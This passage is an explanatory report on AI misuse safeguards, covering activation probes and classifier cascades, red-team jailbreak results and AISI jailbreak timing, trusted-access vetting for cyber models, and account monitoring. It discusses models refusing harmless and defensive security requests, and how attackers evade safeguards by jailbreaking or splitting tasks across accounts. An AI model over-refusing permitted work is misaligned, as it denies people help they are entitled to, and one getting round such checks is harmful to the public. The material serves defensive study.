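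A probe uses calculations that the main model has already done. As the model processes each token (a word or part of a word), it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a stands for the activations, w and b are the values the probe learns, and σ is a function that turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. The calculation takes very little computation. On Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model the researchers used as an example, a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate language model used as the classifier would need about 8 billion.

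A probe is trained on labels for whole conversations, but it has to score each token as it arrives, and a harmful conversation may begin innocently. The researchers therefore gave the most weight in training to the tokens the probe scored as most harmful. If three tokens score −2, 0 and 3, for example, the last gets about 95% of the weight, so the probe isn't penalized for treating the opening as harmless. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not set off an alarm. A score of 8 among 15 zeros, for instance, averages 0.5.

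When the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier examines the conversation, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the system blocks any request with a final score above zero. (This threshold and the scores below are invented.) The man's request gets 3 from the probe and 4 from the classifier, for a final score of 3.45, so the system blocks it. The virologist's question gets 2 from the probe, which reacts to the subject matter, but −3 from the classifier, which recognizes routine troubleshooting. Its final score is −0.25, so the system allows it. Her case is realistic because the researchers found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

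In December 2025, a shadow deployment ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, recording what it would have done without letting it act. The probe sent about 5.5% of requests to the larger classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all requests.

The researchers also paid people to attack each version with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it worked on more than five of the questions, with answers at least half as detailed as those of an unprotected model.

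| Version | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for request and answer | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the final version. They found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours, but no method that worked on all eight questions.

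The cost saving is the clearest result. The gain in protection is less certain because the counts are so small. If the final version were as easy to break as the original, chance would still produce a result at least this favourable about 15% of the time. The bounties and questions also changed between some of the tests. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with the small classifier, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

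Most of the reduction in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% came before the new design added a probe. A later implementation of the original design refused only 0.073% of traffic.

In a separate test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the best probe, used alone, missed about 1.4% of the attacks. The miss rate may be higher in live use, where attackers can adapt to the probe.

### Protection on the models of late 2026

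Anthropic now uses the same approach against cyberattacks. According to NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, a probe screens all traffic on Claude Opus 5 and passes suspicious conversations to a language-model classifier. For chemical and biological risks, Anthropic treats Opus 5 as able to help with known weapons but not novel ones, and gives it the same protections as the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. It then extended these protections to Claude Sonnet 5.5.

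OpenAI's system for Astra also has one check that takes little compute and another that takes more. A fast classifier determines whether a conversation concerns biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model, trained to reason about safety, identifies the kind of threat the answer involves and blocks the answer if the risk is high. In higher-risk uses, classifiers also monitor Astra's activations. If these suggest that a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen until another check is complete, then blocks the answer or lets it continue.

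OpenAI trains the model's refusals in biology separately from the classifiers, so that the two are less likely to miss the same requests. The benefit could be large. Suppose 2% of jailbreak attempts get past the model's own refusals and the classifiers miss 10% of harmful answers. If the failures are independent, only 0.2% of attempts succeed. If the classifiers miss exactly the answers that the model fails to refuse, the figure stays at 2%. (Both rates are invented.)

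Under this system the virologist would probably not get her answer. OpenAI lists troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus among the help it restricts, although vetted life-science organizations can apply for broader access. A better classifier would not help her, because OpenAI would have intended the refusal.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes a similar set of layers: model training, safeguards that operate while the model is answering, monitoring after release and trusted access. According to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*, Google designed Argon to refuse requests that could assist cyberattacks or the development of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It is hard to tell from Google's report how well the layers work. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi complained that many scores in the 217-page report came with no way to tell what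 they meant.

### How long a jailbreak takes

Refusal rates do not measure how much time an attacker would need to bypass a model's safeguards. AISI has come closer to measuring this by recording how long experts take to find a universal jailbreak in several models.

In its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, though the time needed varied widely. For biological misuse, it found a 40-fold increase in that time between two models released six months apart. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies said the time had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models, a factor of 42.

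The time needed to jailbreak a model also depends on the subject of the request. Davies reported that it took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Developers have worked hardest on biology, so a long time there is little evidence that a model will resist requests involving fraud or harassment. A single overall figure for a model's resistance to jailbreaks would hide this difference.

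Scores on capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks, so more capable models are not automatically safer. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort and money a company has put into building and testing its defences. Since the companies can all use broadly similar techniques, this is some of the better evidence that a developer's priorities affect misuse risk.

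These times are a limited measure of safety because they reflect the work of skilled professionals on models from 2025 or earlier. A beginner might take much longer or never succeed, but automation could shorten the search. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

The evidence on Astra's safeguards comes mostly from OpenAI and testers it worked with. Four private companies attacked the safeguards with more information than an ordinary user has, including which layer had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which covered how much forbidden help it unlocked and how much of the model's ability it preserved. But OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that made the model help develop software exploits, and the company added protections against them. One measured part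 of that search used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours.

SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested a version of Astra with its safeguards in place. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio had classified in advance as ones it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The answers to the other 17.1% could vary widely in how dangerous they were, so the result doesn't show how often a harmful request yields a usable recipe. Still, 82.9% is considerably less reassuring than the 97% and 98% in OpenAI's own biology tests, which used different prompts.

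### Harmless requests that get refused

Astra also refused more of the harmless requests in SecureBio's test, 4.7% compared with 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it missed fewer of the harmful ones, 17.1% compared with 33.8%.

OpenAI's own biology test shows the same tradeoff, but a more favorable one. Unsafe responses to severe requests fell from 5.7% to 0.2%, while wrongful refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. OpenAI says in its safety overview that Astra handled more unsafe requests safely and refused fewer harmless ones. That may be true across all subjects, but in the biology test, refusals of harmless requests increased.

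A developer can make a given classifier block fewer harmless requests only by letting it miss more harmful ones. Suppose harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones score 4, and both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the developer sets the threshold so that the classifier blocks 0.38% of harmless requests, it misses about 9% of harmful ones. If the developer raises the threshold so that it blocks only 0.05% of harmless requests, it misses about 24% of harmful ones. Reducing both error rates requires a classifier that separates the two groups better. If harmful requests scored 5 on average, the classifier could block 0.05% of harmless requests and miss only about 4% of harmful ones.

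Harmful requests are rare, so most of the requests that even a very accurate classifier refuses are harmless. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, a service with ten million requests a day receives 100 harmful ones. A system that refuses 0.05% of all requests refuses 5,000 a day. Even if it catches 95 of the 100 harmful requests, about 98% of the requests it refuses are harmless.

Averages across all traffic also hide which users are most affected. Someone planning a holiday will almost never trigger a weapons classifier, while a virologist might do so every day. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a rate for all users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 but not a separate one for biologists. The earlier *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's tests, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 0.23% of harmless requests, but that these refusals were mostly in a few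 areas, including chemical weapons and cybersecurity. Biologists seem to have published few accounts of being wrongly refused, so the effect on research is largely unknown.

Safety classifiers can disrupt programmers' work. *Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, reports that the trigger rate for Anthropic's classifiers on FrontierBench, a coding benchmark, fell from 42% with Claude Fable 5 to 5% with Opus 5. Anthropic's measures of resistance to attack changed little, which suggests that many of the earlier interruptions had not improved safety. thezvi considers this a good tradeoff even if the newer classifiers catch 99% of dangerous use instead of 100%.

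### When attackers and defenders need the same answer

Even a perfect classifier would face the dual-use problem, which arises when the same information serves both good and bad purposes. The problem exists in biology, as the virologist's case shows, but most doctors, students and researchers can do their work without the most dangerous details. In cybersecurity, the overlap is much greater. A defender has to find a flaw before fixing it, and often has to prove that the flaw is serious by building the same working attack a criminal would ask for.

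OpenAI's tests show how much legitimate work its safeguards can block. Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved creating an exploit to demonstrate a flaw under its ordinary safeguards, and 92% under the more permissive settings that OpenAI offers vetted defenders. On simulated attacks like those companies commission to test their own security, completion rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. The model was able to do the work in both cases, so the difference comes almost entirely from OpenAI's restrictions.

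Developers look for distinctions that favour defenders. According to NeuralTrust, any user can have Opus 5 look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but the model blocks the same search in compiled binaries, the form in which companies usually distribute software. The reasoning is that people who have the source code often own it, while someone examining a binary is more likely to be an outsider. The rule is sensible but imprecise, because attackers can read open-source code as easily as defenders can, and security researchers often have good reasons to examine binaries. As thezvi pointed out, the rule also favours companies that publish only binaries.

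Refusing everyone also creates a security risk. If a model helps neither attackers nor defenders, a flaw remains until somebody finds it by other means, and that person may be an attacker using a different model. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the company tried to respond with the ordinary commercial version of Claude, as thezvi understood the reports, although Anthropic could have exempted it from some of the cyber restrictions. The text of a request often doesn't show whether the user is a defender, so developers have begun to rely on information about who is asking. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Google gives vetted defenders access to Argon without its usual guardrails.

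### Whether delay is enough

Every system AISI tested eventually failed, which supports the view that refusals and classifiers only delay a determined attacker. Seven hours spent finding a jailbreak adds little to a plan that takes months. Once a jailbreak is published, other people can use it without that work until the developer blocks it. OpenAI expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for any model of this kind, and says its biological safeguards rely on refusals, blocks and bans to create "meaningful friction".

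OpenAI defends friction on the grounds that a novice trying to produce a pathogen would probably need repeated help, which gives the safeguards more chances to work. Failed attempts also leave a record that the developer can act on.

The red-team figures suggest how long a record an attacker might leave. People attacking Anthropic's final version made about 114 attempts an hour, so someone who took 30 hours to find a jailbreak at that pace would make roughly 3,400 attempts. If each attempt had a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting the account banned (an invented figure), the attacker would have about a 3% chance of finishing with the account intact. This assumes that the chances are independent and that a banned user can't open another account. It doesn't apply to someone who uses a jailbreak someone else found.

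Delaying an attacker helps less when the harmful task is quick. Working without human guidance, Astra took 29 hours to build the browser attack described earlier, and 12 more to adapt it from a test version to the official release. It completed the operating-system attack within 12 hours. An attacker who got past the safeguards once could start a task like that and leave it running overnight. A reviewer who read the logs the next morning might be too late, so monitoring for cyber misuse has to be able to stop a task in progress.

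## Identity checks and restricted access for vetted users

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking, where they make money laundering harder. AI developers use them to decide who gets trusted access to less restricted models. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all adopted some version of trusted access for cybersecurity.

### What banks do and what carries over

Suppose a woman opens a bank account for her restaurant. The bank identifies her from an official document and confirms that the business exists. It then assesses the risk. Restaurants take cash, so the bank expects regular deposits of a few thousand dollars. It monitors the account, and if deposits jump to ten times what the restaurant could plausibly earn, someone investigates. If there seems to be no innocent explanation, the bank reports her to the authorities.

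Banks must file some reports whether or not they suspect anything. The US Bank Secrecy Act requires a bank to report every cash transaction above $10,000, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that criticizes the system. The report includes the name and address of the person making the transaction, the number of their identity document, and the tax number of anyone they are acting for. The bank must file it even for a customer it has known for decades.

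AI developers can identify customers much as banks do, since they can check the same passports. They can also assess risk by asking where an applicant works and what she wants the model for. Monitoring might even work better for developers, because they can usually see the content of every request, while a bank sees names and amounts. Reporting carries over least well, because US banks report under a legal duty and on standard forms, whereas trusted access is the developers' own policy.

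AI developers also have no equivalent of the $10,000 threshold above which US banks must report cash transactions. They have to judge whether a question about network security, for example, is routine or dangerous. And while the same rules apply at every US bank, an attacker can avoid a developer's checks entirely by downloading an open-weight model.

### How OpenAI's scheme grew

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) presents the scheme as a way to reduce the obstacles that safeguards create for defenders. OpenAI expected other companies to release similarly capable models soon, some with open weights, and wanted defenders to have its tools first.

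Individuals went through an automated identity check, and companies could request access for a whole team. Researchers who needed an even more permissive model could ask for an invitation. Approved users still had to follow OpenAI's usage rules, which forbid stealing data, creating malware and testing systems without permission.

In April, OpenAI set out to expand the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and it added higher tiers for users willing to prove more about themselves. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), customers in the highest tiers would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 further trained to refuse fewer security tasks. It would also examine compiled programs for flaws without needing their source code. OpenAI released it first to a limited number of vetted security companies, organizations and researchers.

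The next version came in May. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows what each level of access allowed. A user asked for a working attack on a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. With its ordinary safeguards, GPT-5.5 declined and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. With trusted access, it wrote the attack and a vulnerable practice server to try it on. When the user then asked it to run a command on a live website, GPT-5.5 refused even with trusted access. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for attacking the live site and tested it on the practice server.

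The second request gave the website's address but no proof that the user owned the site or had permission to attack it. OpenAI said it paired this model with stronger verification, monitoring and limits on approved uses. It has to rely on those controls for assurance that the attack is authorized.

In August, OpenAI reorganized the scheme under Daybreak, its line of cybersecurity products. Daybreak Blue gave approved users general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the system-level classifiers that screen for cyberattacks. Daybreak Red added models trained specifically for security work, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or turning ordinary access to a computer into full control.

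| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the classifiers made almost no difference on these requests because GPT-5.6 Sol still refused them. OpenAI chose requests from the more dangerous kinds of security work, so the figures don't show how much Blue helps with reviewing code or analysing malware. They also measure only whether the model answered, not how good its answers were.

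One of OpenAI's examples shows how much preventing misuse depends on vetting users. The prompt was a request for a program that gets past the password protection on a Mac and decrypts the cookies in its Chrome browser, which websites use to recognize someone who has logged in. Either a security tester or a thief might need that program. GPT-5.5-Cyber refused the request, but GPT-5.6-Cyber supplied the program even though the prompt included no reason for wanting it.

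### Terms for Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity, and OpenAI opened access to the model's advanced capabilities more slowly. Fortune (2026) reported that the first testers included the US government and companies already in the trusted-access scheme, but OpenAI declined to name the organizations. OpenAI said Daybreak Blue users would follow.

According to OpenAI, Blue approval alone still did not relax Astra's ordinary safeguards at the end of November. A Blue user could get fewer refusals from Astra only inside an organization approved for Red. GPT-6.2 Astra required Red access itself. In August, OpenAI had said approved individuals could get either tier, but by November individuals could no longer apply for Red, though a few had it as an exception. An independent researcher could therefore get fewer refusals from the cheaper GPT-6 Sol, but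 usually not from either Astra model.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, its most specialized model, on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the limits that researchers set. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that it went first to a small number of approved customers because of concern that attackers could use it to make cyberattacks much more powerful. Red organizations need separate approval to use it. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* lists Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco among the early users.

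OpenAI applies extra controls to GPT-6 Cyber users after approving them. By default, API requests must come from a network that OpenAI has approved, so a stolen access key would not be enough by itself to use the model. OpenAI also checks whether the model's actions are within the user's authority, and it limits requests that could severely damage critical infrastructure.

After approval in either tier, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular employees or projects. In OpenAI's coding app, the user must then turn it on before making a request. These steps keep the permissive settings away from colleagues who don't need them and from any product the organization sells to the public.

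OpenAI also wants to see how people use its permissive models. Some business customers have zero data retention, which means OpenAI does not keep their requests or the model's answers. This protects confidential work, but it leaves OpenAI with little to examine if it later suspects misuse. In April, OpenAI warned that it might restrict permissive models for these customers and for those who use its models through another company's platform. By November, Daybreak approval did not include zero data retention. A project that already had it could use GPT-6 Cyber only after the customer set up an arrangement called Private Safety Processing.

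Customers may not resell Daybreak or build it into services for outsiders. Security companies that want to do so can join a separate partner programme, in which OpenAI helps them build its cyber models into their products. This lets smaller organizations benefit without having their own security team, but OpenAI then relies partly on the security companies to know who their customers are.

### Anthropic's short list and its two models

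Anthropic began with far fewer users. On 7 April, a week before OpenAI's expansion, it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview for defensive work, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that about 40 organizations were getting access at that point. Anthropic said the model was too good at finding and exploiting flaws for a wide release.

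A company can examine 40 organizations one by one, but not thousands of individuals. However, everyone else has to wait. Organizations spent the next two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, and in early June Anthropic extended access to more than 200 companies and governments. Keeping the list of approved organizations short did not prevent unauthorized access to Mythos.

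In June, Anthropic split its strongest models into a public version and one with restricted access. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had safeguards against high-risk requests in cybersecurity and biology. Users of Mythos Preview could move to Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions.

When Fable 5 blocks a request, Anthropic passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, and the user gets that model's response instead of an automatic refusal. Users with harmless requests may therefore still get useful help. An attacker would still have to get past the older model's own safeguards, and could gain no more than that model can provide. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work might go to the older model.

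Anthropic was developing a formal trusted-access programme to decide who could use Mythos 5 and later models, but as of June it had not given a launch date. At that point, a security team could apply to OpenAI through a published process, but could use Mythos only if Anthropic selected its organization.

### How the schemes compare

The comparison below also covers Google's scheme for Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's scheme for biology.

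| Scheme | Who can get in | How the developer chooses | What approved users get |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, organizations, governments | Application, identity or organization checks, account security | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and some other models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations | Application and review of the organization's planned work | Fewer refusals on Astra models; GPT-5.6-Cyber |
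| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Some Red organizations | Separate approval and security setup | OpenAI's most specialized cyber model |
| Anthropic, Mythos | Selected companies and governments | Selection by Anthropic | A less restricted model than the public Fable |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon | Vetted defenders | Vetting by Google | Argon without its usual guardrails |
| OpenAI, biology | Life-science organizations | Application and vetting | Broader help with restricted research |

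At the strictest levels, developers mostly vet organizations and let them choose which employees may use the model. This suits biology better than cybersecurity, where many useful researchers work alone. Most people with a good reason to work on dangerous viruses need a laboratory, and laboratories usually belong to institutions that a developer can look up.

### What happens when a good check meets few criminals

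Like classifiers, identity checks mostly turn away honest people, because malicious ones are rare. Suppose one million people apply for trusted access and 100 of them are malicious. The developer's check stops 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 1% of the others. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

| | Malicious | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
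| Rejected | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Approved | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |

Fewer than 1% of the rejected applicants are malicious, so a rejection is very weak evidence against anyone. The check is still effective, because it reduces the malicious share from one in 10,000 applicants to about one in 99,000 approved users. In the working formula for misuse risk, it cuts this route to usable access by a factor of ten.

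The developer could reduce the harm to honest applicants by letting people appeal rejections. At half an hour each, reviewing all 10,089 rejections would take about 5,000 hours, or two to three people working full time for a year. If the reviewers approved 95% of the honest applicants and 10% of the malicious ones, about 9,500 more honest people would get access, but the number of attackers with access would rise from 10 to 19.

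The calculation also assumes that each attacker applies only once. An attacker who can reapply under new identities, with an independent 10% chance each time, has about a 52% chance of getting in within seven attempts. The strength of the check then depends on how hard it is to obtain another convincing identity. As with other safeguards, the attackers who pass may also be the most dangerous.

Approving only a short list of organizations reduces the expected number of malicious users but doesn't eliminate the risk. If a developer approved 200 organizations with 50 users each, and one user in 10,000 was malicious, it should expect one malicious insider, who might have access to a less restricted model.

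### When the check at the door fails

Developers usually check ordinary accounts less strictly than trusted-access accounts, and a large operation can open many ordinary ones. In 2026, Anthropic accused other AI companies of using large networks of fraudulent accounts to copy its models. This technique, called distillation, involves collecting a model's answers in bulk and training another model to imitate them, and the resulting model may lack the original's safeguards.

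This kind of fraud is hard to catch by examining individual requests, because each one can be harmless. If 10,000 accounts each ask 50 questions a day, they collect 500,000 answers daily, although no single account looks busy. Identity checks can help by making each account more expensive. If a usable false identity cost $50, a figure invented for illustration, that network would cost $500,000 to set up. The operators would have to pay again after each round of bans, though a well-funded company might still consider this cheap.

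Trusted-access checks have had faults. In November 2026, OpenAI told users that it had fixed a technical problem in its verification process and removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts. It asked those users to reapply. OpenAI did not report any misuse, but the episode shows that a verified account may not have gone through the intended check.

Someone can also steal an account after its owner has passed every check, so OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have a hardware security key, a small device that proves the owner is present at login. The device never reveals its secret code and responds only to the genuine website, so a fake login page can't capture anything useful. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager does not qualify. OpenAI first set a 1 September deadline for these keys and later gave existing users until 1 October. Users who turn off the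 required security settings can lose their approval and would then have to verify their identity again.

A hardware key protects an account from thieves, but it doesn't stop the owner from selling the account and sending the key to the buyer.

### Privacy and the cost of collecting identities

Cato argued in November 2026 that governments should not impose broad know-your-customer (KYC) requirements on AI companies. It said KYC makes sense only if many assumptions all hold, including that companies can recognize risky activity precisely, that they will not misuse the information they collect, and that the authorities will act on the reports.

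Cato considers a company that buys AI access for its staff. The developer has a legal duty to ask how many accounts the company needs, what share will be used for cyber work, and what that work involves. It then keeps the company's logs for at least 30 days. Since "cyber-related activity" could include routine software updates, a developer that faces penalties for missing a criminal has good reason to flag every doubtful case. Some companies might avoid security work altogether to escape the scrutiny.

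The records could also help attackers. Descriptions of security work can reveal flaws a company has not yet fixed, and logs from thousands of customers would show where many of them are vulnerable. A thief or a dishonest employee could take the whole collection. Cato also expects some researchers and journalists to stop asking legitimate questions, or to move to open-weight and foreign models, if they know the government might read their requests.

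As evidence, Cato says that in one year US bank-reporting rules cost $59 billion to comply with and produced 28 million reports, but led to only 275 investigations by the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency. That is about 100,000 reports per investigation. The comparison is too harsh, because other agencies may also use the reports and the reporting may deter some criminals from using banks. Even so, Congress has tried to reduce or review the reporting several times since 1994, which suggests that others share Cato's doubts.

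Most of this argument concerns laws that would cover a large share of customers. OpenAI's scheme applies only to people who ask for fewer restrictions, and everyone else can use the ordinary models without it. Cato accepts KYC when a developer gives a small group early access to its most capable systems. Cato's warning about the records is harder to answer because it also applies to voluntary schemes. OpenAI asks applicants to describe their defensive work, and approval doesn't include zero data retention.

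Cato would first try heavier penalties, better-funded enforcement and stronger security practices. These measures are worthwhile anyway, but they work slowly, and penalties do little to deter attackers in countries that won't prosecute them. Cato makes a similar point about foreign offenders when it questions whether KYC reports would lead to arrests.

### Developers choosing who may defend themselves

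Vetting gives developers new power over the security industry. Axios argued that security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also compete on access to models. If a few approved companies find flaws and build products that others cannot match, Anthropic and OpenAI will have helped decide which companies succeed.

Developers also have a commercial interest in which users they approve. Fortune reported that OpenAI regards sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. A large customer may be both the safest applicant and the most profitable one, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it got access because of its safety or its profitability.

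OpenAI anticipated the criticism in April, saying it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised clear, objective criteria and wanted to automate more of the decisions. It also says that buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

The answer is fairly convincing for an identity check, but less so for the higher tiers. OpenAI considers, among other things, an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity community, which leaves a lot of room for judgement. Applicants who fail identity verification can't get OpenAI's support staff to overrule the decision or explain the checks behind it. Shevlane suggests that developers could hand access decisions to other bodies, which would address the conflict of interest. An outside body would still need to decide quickly, since an organization under attack can't wait two months.

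### Defenders left outside

Some honest defenders can't get access. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and individuals need a paid plan and a hardware key. Small organizations may also lack the staff to manage the setup. These groups often have the weakest defences.

OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidized Daybreak access over six months for state and local governments, operators of critical infrastructure, community banks, nonprofits and the people who maintain open-source software. The subsidy helps organizations that can't afford the service, but not those in excluded regions or those that fail the vetting.

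People without access can still benefit when approved users fix software that everyone relies on. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, the model developed exploits for 948 flaws in the kernel of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet. The search reportedly cost $1.2 million, or roughly $1,300 per flaw. International Business Times Australia reported that 588 of the flaws were previously unknown and that outside confirmation of OpenAI's results was limited. A small hospital that installs the resulting updates is safer even without access to Daybreak, but it still has to find the mistakes in its own network itself.

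Approved users have also complained about refusals and limits. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from frontier models. After GPT-6 Cyber came out, The Vanguard USA relayed a TechCrunch report that some researchers thought the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

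How serious this is depends on how far open-weight models lag behind. AISI found that DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro was comparable on cyber tasks to Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, whereas the gap in 2025 was six to ten months. AISI cautions that this result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the lag stays near five months, approved defenders have about that long to fix flaws before attackers can find them with an unrestricted model of similar strength. Defenders still waiting for approval by then will have benefited from the restriction only through fixes that others made.

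### Identity as a guide to intent

Cato describes two people who make the same request to map the exposed services on a hospital network. One is testing the network for a group of rural hospitals, and the other belongs to a ransomware gang. If the developer asks what they are doing, the honest tester will tell the truth and the criminal will claim to be a tester. Cato concludes that know-your-customer (KYC) checks select for honesty more than they catch criminals.

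An attacker can try to avoid detection by spreading a task across several AI accounts or developers, or by running part of it on an open-weight model. Some bank customers did something similar when they split their cash into smaller deposits to avoid reports on amounts above $10,000, and Congress responded by making that a crime. Splitting up an AI task takes less effort than splitting up cash and is harder to notice.

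The objection is strong against a scheme that takes applicants at their word, but weaker when the developer can verify their claims. For example, OpenAI could ask the hospital group whether it had hired the tester, and the gang would then need a real client or a convincing fake one. A criminal group can register a security company, but doing so takes time and creates records that investigators can follow. Checking identity also makes misuse riskier for approved users, because a developer that knows their legal names can report them to the police.

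Neither measure helps if an employee was honest when she applied but later becomes angry with her company, runs into debt or starts working for someone else. Her passport won't show the change. Cato's two users differ most clearly in how they later use the map. The tester checks the systems she has permission to examine and writes a report for the hospitals, while the gang starts copying patient files. A developer can tell them apart at that point only if it is still monitoring what they do.

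## Monitoring accounts and acting on what is found

Account monitoring means analyzing use across conversations and accounts to find misuse, then responding with bans, limits or reports. A classifier has to assess a request or an answer within seconds, while investigators can take weeks and use information that no single conversation contains, such as what the same person asked last month, where the connection comes from and which other accounts share a payment card.

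### Harmless requests that add up

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a procurement manager in Moscow who had Claude find suppliers, draft requests for price quotes and write tender documents. The requests looked routine individually but together formed a scheme to get around European trade controls by buying goods through intermediaries in China and Hong Kong, probably for Russian government and defence customers.

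A Chinese app studio similarly hid a fraud in conversations that each looked like ordinary role-play. During two weeks in April 2026, its dating apps used more than 4,700 Claude personas to talk with at least 25,000 people, although the studio advertised the service as fully human.

Suppose, using invented figures, that one user in 100,000 is an attacker and that attackers make certain kinds of requests twice as often as honest users do. After one such request, the chance that the user is an attacker is about 1 in 50,000, which is far too low to act on. After ten from the same account, it is about 1%, and after twenty it is about 91%. If an attacker makes the twenty requests from twenty accounts, the chance for each account stays at about 1 in 50,000 until someone links them.

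This calculation treats every request as independent evidence, which overstates how much repeated requests show. A professional security tester may make twenty suspicious requests for one innocent reason, so the twentieth adds little to what the first few showed. Someone therefore has to check whether the user has such a reason.

### From one blocked request to a network of accounts

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that would make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's reviewers noticed that the research would take place at a military institute, so they opened a wider investigation.

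Anthropic found a platform that gave access to AI models to dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. The platform sent its traffic through servers in the United States, and its developers also used Claude through unofficial resellers. Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and passed its findings to the other AI companies affected and to government authorities.

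Other investigations also start from a signal, such as a blocked request, a burst of activity too fast for a human, or a connection through a network that fraudsters are known to use. A language model can then summarize thousands of messages for a person to read, and Anthropic's investigators have used Claude extensively for this kind of analysis. Reviewers decide what to do with the account and look for others that the same people control. Instead of banning a suspicious user, Anthropic can require them to verify their identity, and OpenAI can apply the stricter refusal boundary described earlier. If the misuse has harmed someone, the developer may also warn the victim.

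Banning linked accounts makes it harder for an attacker to continue, but it also stops legitimate work. For instance, Anthropic found nine accounts belonging to a Russian team building software for an autonomous drone swarm. The team had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance jobs.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-known investigation of this kind began in mid-September 2025, when Anthropic detected a group of hackers using Claude to break into organizations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) names the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state.

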